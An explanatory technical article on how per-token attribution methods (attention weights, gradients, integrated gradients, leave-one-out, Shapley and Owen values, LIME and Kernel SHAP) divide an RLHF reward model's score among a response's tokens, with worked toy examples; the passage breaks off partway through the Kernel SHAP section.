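# Do per-token attributions show what a reward model rewards?

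## What does a reward model score, and what would it mean for one token to earn part of it?

Developers train chat assistants partly on human preferences. People compare responses to the same prompt, a neural network learns to predict which response they will prefer, and a language model then learns to write responses that the network scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the scoring network is the reward model. It takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number.

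That number covers the whole response, which may run to hundreds of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model handles one at a time). Per-token attribution is an attempt to divide the number among the tokens according to how much each contributed. Some researchers want the resulting figures to explain the reward model, while others use them as rewards when training a language model. Much of the subject's difficulty arises because a division can help training a good deal even if it is wrong about the reward model.

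### One score for a whole response

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the usual steps in training a reward model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. They then took a language model, removed the final layer, which produces next-token predictions, and trained the rest to output a single number.

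The Bradley-Terry model connects pairs to scores. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers item A to item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, gives

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the network to lower the loss −log P(A preferred to B) on pairs in which people chose A. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this loss equals log 2, about 0.693, when the two responses score the same, and approaches zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the scores have no fixed zero.

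The formula does fix the size of a point. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, the model gives it a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a gap of 2 points means 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so crediting a token with one point means claiming that it multiplied the response's odds of winning by about 2.7.

These odds are the reward model's predictions, and people's actual preferences may differ. InstructGPT's reward models, when trained on some labellers and tested on others, correctly predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Since such a model sometimes mispredicts what people prefer, a correct account of what it rewards has to include those mistakes.

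The place where the number comes out matters for everything that follows. The network computes a vector, the hidden state, at every token, and each vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last position has the whole response behind it. The reward model multiplies the hidden state there by a learned set of weights w and adds a constant:

r = w · h(last token) + b

A programmer can also apply the same weights at the earlier positions and get a number for every token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, printed these numbers for a short summary of a Reddit post. They began at −4.87, fell to −7.04 at the word "for", rose to 0.24 at the closing question mark and reached 0.65 at the end-of-text token, which is the summary's score. The −7.04 isn't a penalty for the word "for", because the training loss never used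 that output. Huang and colleagues also found that almost all the outputs before the end token were negative, for every policy and reward model they tried.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested how well a reward model's outputs at earlier tokens identify the preferred response. Reward models trained in the standard way on seven base models picked the preferred response in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs when read at the last token. When read halfway through each response, the same models picked it in 48.0% to 60.1% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained with a different objective on the largest of the seven bases reached 88.9% from the same half-responses, so at that size the first half already contained most of the information, but standard training had not made the halfway scores reflect it.

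### Generation one token at a time

The language model that learns from the score is called the policy, and what it does can be described in two ways. InstructGPT's training setup treated the entire response as one action that earned one reward, which allows no feedback on a single word. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the response as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the choice of the next token, which is then added to the state. The reward is sparse in this description, because every token gets zero except the last, which gets the reward model's whole score.

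In practice the other tokens do not go entirely unrewarded. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from, the reference model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives its usual form at token t:

−β (log π(token t | text so far) − log π_ref(token t | text so far))

Here π is the probability under the current policy, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the term. The term is meant to stop the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well. Chan and colleagues point out that it contains no information about how to raise the reward model's score, so that score stays sparse even when every token receives some reward.

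Two training algorithms recur in the experiments on attribution. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a value model alongside the policy to estimate, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that follows minus this estimate. PPO makes a token more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) names two drawbacks of the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when the score arrives only at the last one.

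That paper's alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no value model. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the same result as its advantage. The paper also tests a variant with a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. In that variant, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step scores from its own step onward.

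### Paying the score out in shares

Reward redistribution splits the single reward at the end of a response into shares among its tokens. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses a toy response, "I like apples", with a score of 2.1. The table treats each word as a token and compares three ways of assigning the 2.1. The attributed shares are invented for illustration, and the drift penalty is left out. The last column gives the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from a token to the end.

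| Payment | I | like | apples | Reward-to-go at each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 |
| Even split | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1, 1.4, 0.7 |
| Attributed shares | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.1, 2.0, 0.8 |

PPO reinforces a token according to the rewards that follow it as well as its own share. In RLHF, later rewards usually count in full for earlier tokens, because the discount factor is 1 in the standard setup that *Back to Basics* (2024) describes. The first token is therefore credited with the same total of 2.1 under all three schemes, although its own share ranges from 0 to 0.7. This makes "sparse" a slightly misleading word, since the early tokens do get credit for the final score. But they all get the same credit, so any differences between them have to come from the value model's estimates. Redistribution changes when the reward arrives, and under certain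 conditions it leaves the best policy unchanged.

The shares can be computed in many ways. Chan and colleagues take them from the attention weights inside the reward model. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates each token's marginal effect on the reward, using a padding token (a filler symbol that carries no text) in place of any absent token, and normalises the effects into weights. The even split requires no access to the reward model's internals.

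A developer who suspects that a reward model favours long answers or flattery would like to use the same figures to see which words earned the points. These preferences matter because, as Nadaf (2026) writes in *reward-lens*, a policy trained against a reward model with the wrong preferences adopts them and often amplifies them. Figures that point to the wrong words are no use for explaining the score, even if they make training faster.

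### Faithful, plausible, useful

The standard terms for judging an explanation come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. When the per-token shares are used for training, their usefulness also matters. They are useful if a policy that learns from them ends up better, or learns faster, than one that learns from the plain score.

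An attribution can easily look right to readers without being faithful to what the reward model computes. Suppose a reward model gives extra points for bullet points and ignores factual errors. A heat-map that marks a false sentence as lowering the score will look right but be unfaithful. A heat-map that puts most of the score on the bullet symbols will look broken, but it is correct and is the one the developer needs. An attribution can also be useful without being faithful. Chan and colleagues found that splitting the score evenly across tokens can steady training on long responses, even though every token gets the same share whatever the reward model computes.

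Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point with an invented system that helps people decide when to trust a model. Its heat-map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users do better with it because the highlighted punctuation warns them off the wrong answers, yet every heat-map is false by construction. They conclude that neither users' performance nor human judgement of an explanation's quality should count as evidence of faithfulness. They exclude human-provided correct answers for the same reason. For reward models, this rules out testing an attribution by checking whether its lowest-scoring tokens match the errors that annotators marked. A match could mean that the attribution is good, but a mismatch could equally mean that the reward model missed the errors and the attribution showed this correctly.

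"The process by which the model reached its output" is still too vague to test, so it helps to treat an attribution as a prediction of how the score will change when the text changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness this way for language models in general, and the definition also applies to reward models. An attribution is faithful for a given model, family of interventions and tolerance if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the change predicted from the attribution differs from the observed change by no more than the tolerance. The second, validity, is that the changed inputs are of a kind that training prepared the model for, because otherwise the output reflects how the model handles strange input.

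A claim that an attribution is "faithful" has to name the family of interventions it covers, because an attribution can predict the effect of one change to a response and not another. Suppose a response reads "The bridge opened in 1932. I hope this helps!" and scores 2.0, of which an attribution assigns 0.8 to the closing sentence. If we delete that sentence and the score drops to 1.2, the attribution has predicted correctly. If we replace it with padding tokens, the score might fall to −1, since the reward model rarely saw padding in the middle of a response during training. If we replace it with another friendly closing, the score may not change. All three results could hold for the same reward model, but the 0.8 matches only the deletion.

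Existing methods have trouble meeting the validity condition. *Unlocking Token Rewards* justifies its padding token by arguing that the token almost never occurs inside a reasoning response and so carries little meaning. Under the definition of Madsen and colleagues, that rarity is a defect. They build language models with trained-in attributions, so a strict standard suits them, but the objection doesn't depend on their approach. Cutting a whole sentence is more likely to be valid than blanking a word, because what remains usually still reads like a response someone might have written.

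It also doesn't help much that the shares add up to the score. Nadaf splits the reward among the network's layers instead of the tokens. The final hidden state is a sum of what the layers add to it, so the contributions plus a constant equal the reward exactly. Even so, a layer's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, because removing a layer changes what later layers compute. A matching total means even less for tokens, because many methods simply rescale the token shares to sum to the score.

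No list of token shares could achieve perfect agreement under every possible change, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such explanations, describes the available tests of faithfulness as proxies that make different assumptions and whose results can change with the task and the model.

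### Token scores that a model learned to give

Some systems are trained to produce a number for each token, and these numbers are not attributions in the sense above. Nikulkov's method adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, one pulling the output at each token toward the final score and the other pulling it toward the output at the next token. The aim is for the output at each token to equal the expected final score given the text so far. When the resulting model scored a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, its output dropped sharply at the 10 and then partly recovered, while a standard reward model's output fluctuated throughout.

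*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) instead derives token rewards from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It bases each token's reward on how much more probable the token is under the DPO-trained model than under the reference model.

Such scores describe the model that produces them. Nikulkov compared a DPO-style token scorer with a standard reward model trained on the same preference data. The token scorer reached 78.2% to 84.4% accuracy on complete responses, below the standard model on every base model, so its token scores come from a different and somewhat less accurate model. Nikulkov's own method nearly matched the standard model's accuracy. But equal accuracy does not show that two models reward the same words, so a developer cannot learn what an existing reward model rewards by examining a replacement.

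A good learned token score predicts how the response will turn out, while a good attribution predicts how a particular reward model's score will change, even where that model is wrong. *Unlocking Token Rewards* combines both. It uses a process reward model, trained to score reasoning steps, and then divides each step's score among its tokens by attribution. The process reward model may misjudge the step, or the attribution may not reflect what the model responded to.

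## How do attention weights and gradients turn one score into token scores?

Running a reward model on a response (a forward pass) produces the score and many intermediate values. Attention Based Credit, the method of Chan and colleagues, uses some of those values directly to divide the score among the tokens. Gradient methods also need a backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the score is to each token.

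### Attention Based Credit

Most reward models are transformers, networks in which each position repeatedly gathers information from earlier positions. In every layer, the final position computes a query vector q, and each position i supplies a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The attention weight that the final position puts on position i is

α_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

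where d is the length of the query and key vectors. This formula, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The layer then passes on the weighted average of the value vectors. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

Chan and colleagues take the weights from the last layer, at the final position, and average them over the heads. Some of the weight falls on the prompt, which the policy didn't write, so they drop that part and rescale the rest to sum to 1. Token i's share of the score r is then α_i r. A setting β between 0 and 1 mixes these shares with the sparse reward:

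reward at token i = β α_i r + (1 − β) r × [1 if i is the last token, otherwise 0]

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the response is "Canberra, I think" and the score is 2.0. The example below uses invented numbers for two attention heads and four tokens.

| | Canberra | , | I | think | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Head 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
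| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rescaled over the response | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Rewards with β = 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Rewards with β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the whole score. The word "think" therefore gets 0.4 here even if hedging lowers the reward model's score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a possible replacement, DeepLIFT, an older attribution method that detects negative contributions but needs much more computation.

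They chose the last layer because they considered it the most relevant to the prediction. But that layer supplies only part of the final hidden state, which the reward model uses to compute its score. In Nadaf's decomposition, the final hidden state of a model with L layers is a sum of 2L + 1 parts, so in a 32-layer model the last layer's attention output is one of 65 parts. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) also uses attention to decide which tokens of a reasoning response should get more credit, but it averages over the middle third of the layers. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

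Chan and colleagues tried a variant that takes the attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model. They reasoned that a capable language model pays less attention to prepositions and filler words, whatever it is writing. These weights can pick out the words that carry the content, but the policy isn't used to compute the score.

### From a gradient to the effect of a swap

A network first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector that often has thousands of coordinates. The gradient gives the slope of the score along each coordinate. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the tokens.

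A researcher still has to turn each gradient vector into a single number. The vector's length is one option, but it shows only how sensitive the score is to the token, and not whether the token helped. P2T (Process-to-Token), the method in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, starts instead from the effect of swapping in a padding token:

I_i = R(E) − R(E with e_i replaced by e_pad)

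Here E is the list of the text's token embeddings and e_i is the embedding of token i. Computing this exactly takes one extra forward pass per token.

A first-order Taylor expansion avoids those passes by treating the score as a straight line. If a token's embedding moves by a vector δ, the score changes by approximately the gradient times δ. Swapping in the padding token moves the embedding by δ = e_pad − e_i, so

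R(E with e_i replaced by e_pad) ≈ R(E) + ∇_i R · (e_pad − e_i)

where ∇_i R is the gradient for token i. Subtracting both sides from R(E) gives

I_i ≈ ∇_i R · (e_i − e_pad)

If the reference input is a vector of zeros, this becomes ∇_i R · e_i, which researchers call gradient times embedding. The gradient doesn't depend on the reference input, so a single backward pass is enough to compare the estimates for padding, zeros or any other reference.

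These estimates can be positive or negative. For "Canberra, I think" they might be 1.2, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, which would mean the answer raised the score and the hedge lowered it.

### How P2T pays out its estimates

Within each reasoning step s, P2T converts the estimates for the tokens into weights and adds the weighted shares to R_s, the reward that the process reward model gives the step:

w_i = |I_i| / Σ_j |I_j|

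reward at token i = R_s + η w_i R_s

The sum runs over the tokens in the step, and η is 0.5 by default. Suppose the four-token example is one step with a reward of 2.0. The absolute values add to 2.0, so the weights are 0.6, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, and the tokens receive 2.6, 2.05, 2.1 and 2.25. Taking absolute values removes the hedge's minus sign, so "think" receives more than the comma.

These rewards sum to 9.0 rather than the step reward of 2.0, because every token receives the full step reward before its share is added. In a step of N tokens, the total is (N + η) R_s. The attributed part is also small when the step is long. With 100 tokens, a token of average influence gets 1.005 times the step reward, and no token can get more than 1.5 times. The paper justifies the shared baseline by the noise in the gradient estimates, which could otherwise destabilise training.

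The version in the CVPR 2026 proceedings used a softmax instead of absolute values. It also stated that the token rewards sum exactly to the original reward, but its formula contradicts this because it too gives the full reward to every token. The revised paper of October 2026 drops the claim.

The revised paper also tests a signed rule, which adds η w_i |R_s| if the estimate is positive and subtracts it if negative. With η at 0.5, the subtraction removes at most half of the step reward, so even this rule can't penalise a token in a well-rewarded step. P2T adds the result directly to the token's GRPO advantage, so a token gets no credit for the shares of later tokens, unlike in PPO.

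### Grad2Reward and the judge's verdict

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient times embedding to a judge, a language model that is given a response and a criterion and outputs "True" or "False". The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Each criterion has a weight that counts toward the response's score if the response is judged to meet the criterion. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights.

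The quantity they attribute is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to its verdict. For each token t they compute

b_t = ∇_t log p(verdict) · e_t

and convert the results into shares with a softmax:

share_t = exp(b_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(b_k / τ)

The temperature τ controls how concentrated the shares are. If the four estimates are again 1.2, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 57%, 19%, 14% and 10%. A temperature of 0.25 gives the first token 98%. The softmax makes every share positive, so a token whose negative estimate counts against the verdict still receives part of the reward.

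A token's reward is the sum of its shares of the satisfied criteria, each multiplied by the criterion's weight, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose a response satisfies a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and commits a fault worth −2. Its total reward is (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.375. A token with 10% of the first criterion and 60% of the fault receives (0.5 − 1.2) / 8, or about −0.09. Tokens can lose reward only through criteria that describe faults. The method runs no backward pass for the missed criterion, so it doesn't show which words caused the response to miss it.

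A softmax does not remove differences of scale, although Zhang and colleagues introduce it because the raw estimates vary in scale. Multiplying every estimate by ten makes the shares much more concentrated. The judge's confidence also changes the scale. The slope of log p with respect to the log-odds of the verdict is 1 − p, so for the same influence on the log-odds, a judge that is 99% sure gives estimates 50 times smaller than one that is 50% sure. Dividing the four estimates above by 50 leaves every token with a share between 24.7% and 25.5%, so at a fixed temperature, a very confident verdict splits the score almost evenly.

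Training uses the reward-to-go of these shares. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues replace the judge with an outcome reward model and take the gradient of its single score for the response, V. This version is the closest to an ordinary reward model, and the paper describes it in two ways. In the text, the shares are multiplied by V and the last token receives V again, for a total of 2V. In the pseudocode, the shares are not multiplied by V, so the total is 1 + V, and every token but the last has a positive reward even when the response has a bad score.

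### Comparing a token with its alternatives

A training update doesn't replace tokens with padding. It makes the chosen token more or less probable and shifts probability to or from the other candidates. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, build their estimate around that shift. Their reference input is the average embedding of all the tokens the policy could have written at that position, weighted by their probabilities. For a candidate token b with embedding W_b they compute

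C(b) = ∇R · (W_b − Σ_c p(c) W_c)

which estimates how much better b would score than the policy's average choice. They then estimate how the score would respond if training made the chosen token a more probable:

d = [p(a) C(a) − Σ_b p(b)² C(b)] / σ

where σ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise rewards. If the policy was certain of the token, the average embedding equals the token's own embedding and d is zero. A word that grammar forces therefore has a d near zero, however much the reward model would object to padding in its place.

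The method multiplies the response's GRPO advantage A by a weight for each token. The weight is the number of tokens times a softmax of A d / τ, so the weights are positive and average 1. Tokens that should raise the score get larger weights when the advantage is positive, and tokens that should lower the score get larger weights when it is negative, so that training suppresses them more.

### When the straight line is wrong

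All these gradient methods assume that the score keeps changing at the rate it has at the actual response. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the same assumption for components inside a language model, such as attention heads. Applied to an embedding that moves by δ, their analysis gives

actual change = ∇R · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian matrix H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. The estimate keeps only the first term, so its error grows with the square of the distance moved, while the remainder after the Hessian term grows with the cube. The method is designed for small changes, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a word with a padding token.

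Zhang and Wang propose checking an estimate by dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate. A result far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound. A result near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. Computing the curvature term takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass. Adding it to the estimate in five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. But the correction applies to one component at a time, so using it on every token would lose the estimate's computational advantage. Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the components that fail the check.

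Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

Gradient-based estimates can fail when the reward saturates. Suppose a reward model gives up to one point for politeness, and a response has twice as much politeness as it needs to earn that point. Slightly more or less politeness wouldn't change the score, so the gradient and the estimated contribution are both zero, even though removing all the politeness would lower the score by a full point.

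Attention weights saturate in the same way, and *AtP* (2024) identifies this as a case where a linear estimate is particularly poor. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the attention score, the number that goes into the softmax, has changed by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.01, that change is about 4.6. A linear estimate puts the resulting weight at about 0.06, but the true value is about 0.50. A gradient taken at the original response will therefore largely miss the effect of a swap that redirects the reward model's attention to a word that had received very little.

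### Integrated gradients

The standard repair is to measure the slope at many points between the reference input and the actual response, and average the results. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced this method as integrated gradients. With E′ for a reference in which every response token is, say, padding, token i receives

IG_i = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫ ∇_i R(E′ + t(E − E′)) dt, for t from 0 to 1

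In the politeness example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer of one point.

Integrated gradients also satisfy completeness, meaning that the token scores sum to R(E) − R(E′), the difference between the actual score and the reference score. This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum over tokens of (e_i − e′_i) · ∇_i R, and integrating this rate along the path gives the total change.

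Gradient times embedding doesn't guarantee that the token scores add up to the change in score when all the tokens are removed. Suppose the score is x times y, where x and y represent two words that earn a point only when both are present. At x = y = 1 both slopes are 1, so each word gets 1 and the sum is 2, although removing both words lowers the score by only 1. Integrated gradients avoid this double counting by giving each word 0.5. Zhang and colleagues justify gradient times embedding by expanding the judge's output as all the embeddings go to zero together, which is the same situation in which the double counting occurs.

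Completeness still allows more than one way to divide the score. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates the result that any path from the reference to the input preserves the total. If x rises from 0 to 1 before y moves, the score stays at 0 until y rises, so y gets all the credit. The straight path treats the two words alike because it moves them together. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and it identifies sets of conditions that uniquely determine the method.

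In practice, a sum over m points approximates the integral, as *GrAInS* (2025) describes, and each point takes a forward and a backward pass. *GrAInS* uses attributions to steer language models and found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) applies integrated gradients to reasoning text, using padding as the reference and summing the coordinates into one signed score per token.

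Integrated gradients account for the whole difference between two scores, but they require extra passes and depend partly on how the network behaves on inputs unlike any it was trained on. Halfway along the path, every embedding is a blend of a word and a padding token, which no text produces. A plain gradient, by contrast, is computed on the real response.

It is unclear whether P2T's main results depend on this repair. The CVPR version reports 53.8% average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks with integrated gradients and 52.6% with the first-order estimate, but gives no formula for the integrated version. The revised paper does not mention integrated gradients. It reports the same two figures for a different comparison, 53.8% with absolute values and 52.6% with the signed rule.

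### Cost, sign and total

| Method | Passes through the scoring model | Can a token's share be negative? | What the shares add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Based Credit | The forward pass that gives the score | Only if the whole score is negative | The score |
| Gradient times embedding, unprocessed | One forward, one backward | Yes | No fixed total |
| P2T | One forward, and one backward per step reward | Only if the step reward is negative | (N + η) times the step reward |
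| Grad2Reward with a judge | One forward per criterion, and one backward per satisfied criterion | Yes, through criteria with negative weights | The response's total reward |
| Hu and colleagues | One forward, one backward | Weights are positive, so the advantage keeps its sign | Weights average 1 |
| Integrated gradients | m forward, m backward | Yes | The score minus the reference score |

Getting attention weights takes almost no extra compute, but only if the software keeps them. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* runs an additional forward pass to extract them. P2T's paper describes its method as taking a single forward and backward pass. This is accurate for one step reward, but a response with ten steps has ten rewards to differentiate.

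Scores from reward models trained on preference pairs have no fixed zero, which is a further problem for dividing up the score itself. If a response scores −1 and a developer adds 3 to every score, each token's share under Attention Based Credit changes from negative to positive. The unprocessed gradient estimates and the integrated gradients stay the same, because adding a constant changes neither the slopes nor the difference between two scores.

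## How do deletion, Shapley values and prefix scores divide the reward?

Another way to find out what a word contributed is to change the response and score it again. This needs only the reward model's scores, so it avoids the doubts about attention weights and the straight-line assumption behind gradients. Methods of this kind differ in which altered texts they score and how they turn the scores into shares.

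A two-word response is enough to compare them. Suppose someone asks how a film was, the answer is "not good", and the reward model prefers praise. Its scores, invented for this example, are:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not good | −2 |

An even split gives each word −1 and ignores the first three rows.

### Leave-one-out scores

A token's leave-one-out score is the score of the whole response minus the score of the response without that token:

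LOO_i = r(response) − r(response without token i)

Deleting "not" leaves "good", which scores 2, so "not" gets −2 − 2 = −4. Deleting "good" leaves "not", which scores 0, so "good" gets −2 − 0 = −2. The two results add up to −6, three times the actual score of −2, because either deletion breaks up the phrase, so the sum counts the phrase's effect twice.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* defines the response without a token as the response with a padding token in that token's place, which keeps the length the same. *AttriBoT* (2024), which measures how much each source in a language model's prompt affects the probability of the model's answer, instead deletes the source.

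Either version takes 301 forward passes for a 300-token response. *AttriBoT* notes that for a long prompt this can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the answer.

### Shapley values

The leave-one-out score measures what a word adds when all the other words are present. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages what the word adds over every order in which the words could be introduced. The order determines only which words are present at each stage. The words keep their places in the sentence, so "not good" never becomes "good not".

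| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0 − 0 = 0 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| "good", then "not" | −2 − 2 = −4 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | −2 | 0 |

For N units of text, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other units, and v(S) is the score when only the units in S are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the units in S come before unit i.

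*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, by Ryan Koo and colleagues, applies the formula to "I like apples", the toy response with a score of 2.1, using invented scores for its eight masked versions. In the paper's table, "I" adds 0.3 when added first, 0.4 after "like", 0.1 after "apples" and 0.4 after both. Weighting these by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives "I" a Shapley value of 0.32. "Like" gets 0.62 and "apples" gets 1.17. (Two of the four steps in the paper's worked calculation use scores that don't match its table, but the final values do match.) The leave-one-out scores from the same table are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, which add up to 2.4.

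The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, together:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the score of the whole response, if the empty response counts as 0.
- Symmetry: two units that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal shares.
- Null player: a unit that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a developer adds the scores of two reward models, each unit's share of the sum equals the sum of its two shares.

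These axioms settle how to divide the scores v(S), but they don't settle how to score a response with words missing.

### SCAR

In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values as training rewards. To compute v(S), they keep the units in S in their original places, fill the other positions with blank spaces and run the reward model on the result. They write that v(S) would ideally be the expected score when the policy fills in the missing parts, and they treat the blanks as a practical approximation. One limitation they list is that the method assumes the reward model can meaningfully score partial text.

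They set v to 0 for the empty response instead of running the reward model on it. This makes the shares add up to the full score, but it also makes them depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If a developer adds 3 to every score, each of the N shares rises by 3/N, regardless of the unit's content.

A unit's share becomes a reward at its last token. As in Attention Based Credit, a parameter, here called α, mixes the shares with the sparse reward. It ranges from 0 (only the sparse reward) to 1 (only the shares).

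Cao and colleagues used α = 1 for summaries and α = 0.8 for film reviews and for following instructions. They also added the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Unlike attention weights, the shares can be negative even when the whole score is positive. In one example from the paper, the policy continues a film review by calling some scenes "disturbing to sit through" and then praises a "powerful and moving story". "Moving" gets a share of 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, while "disturbing" gets −0.5 and "sit" −1.8. A reader would probably expect "disturbing" to get the larger penalty, which makes the shares less plausible but doesn't show that they are unfaithful.

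### Reducing the number of texts to score

An exact Shapley calculation scores every combination of units, which is 2^N texts for N units. The summaries in SCAR's experiments were 53 tokens long, so treating each token as a unit would require about 9 quadrillion scores per summary.

One remedy is to use larger units. Cao and colleagues use a parser to group words into phrases for medium-length responses, and treat each sentence as a unit for long ones. On the summarisation task, a thousand training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases, even though both versions also used the approximation described next. The two reward curves were similar, but Cao and colleagues ran each version only once because the token version took so much compute.

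Larger units also give less detail. If "not good" is one unit, it gets −2 as a whole, and the method doesn't show how the two words share it. The −2 appears at "good" only because the phrase ends there.

The other remedy is the Owen value, which groups the units before averaging. To calculate a unit's share, it tries different combinations within that unit's own group but keeps or removes each of the other groups as a whole. Cao and colleagues build nested groups with a simple parsing rule and report that the number of reward-model queries then grows with N² instead of 2^N. For 53 tokens, N² is 2,809.

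They describe Owen values as an approximation to Shapley values. Koo and colleagues also use Owen values but claim that the two are provably equal. Their toy table shows that this isn't true in general. If "like apples" forms a group, "I" can be added before both words or after both, but never between them. The Owen values for the three words are 0.35, 0.60 and 1.15, compared with Shapley values of 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. The totals agree and the differences here are small, but the shares depend partly on how the parser grouped the words.

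### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP treat attribution as a regression problem. They score a collection of masked texts and fit a simple formula to the scores:

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + … + φ_N z_N

Here z_i is 1 if token i is present and 0 if a mask replaces it. The coefficient φ_i is the token's attribution. As Koo and colleagues set it out, the fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) [r(masked text z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

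where π(z) is the weight on each masked text and Ω(g) is an optional penalty on complicated formulas. Both methods can work from a sample of the possible masks.

LIME gives more weight to masked texts that are closer to the original. Suppose the weight halves with each masked word, so that "not good" has weight 1, each single word has weight 0.5 and the empty text has weight 0.25. With no penalty, the best fit gives "not" −2.67 and "good" −0.67. If the empty text has no weight, the fit gives −4 and −2, which are the leave-one-out scores. The choice of weights can therefore change the attribution considerably, even with the same reward model and masked texts.

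Kernel SHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. For a text with s of its N tokens present, the weight is

π = (N − 1) / [C(N, s) × s × (N − s)]

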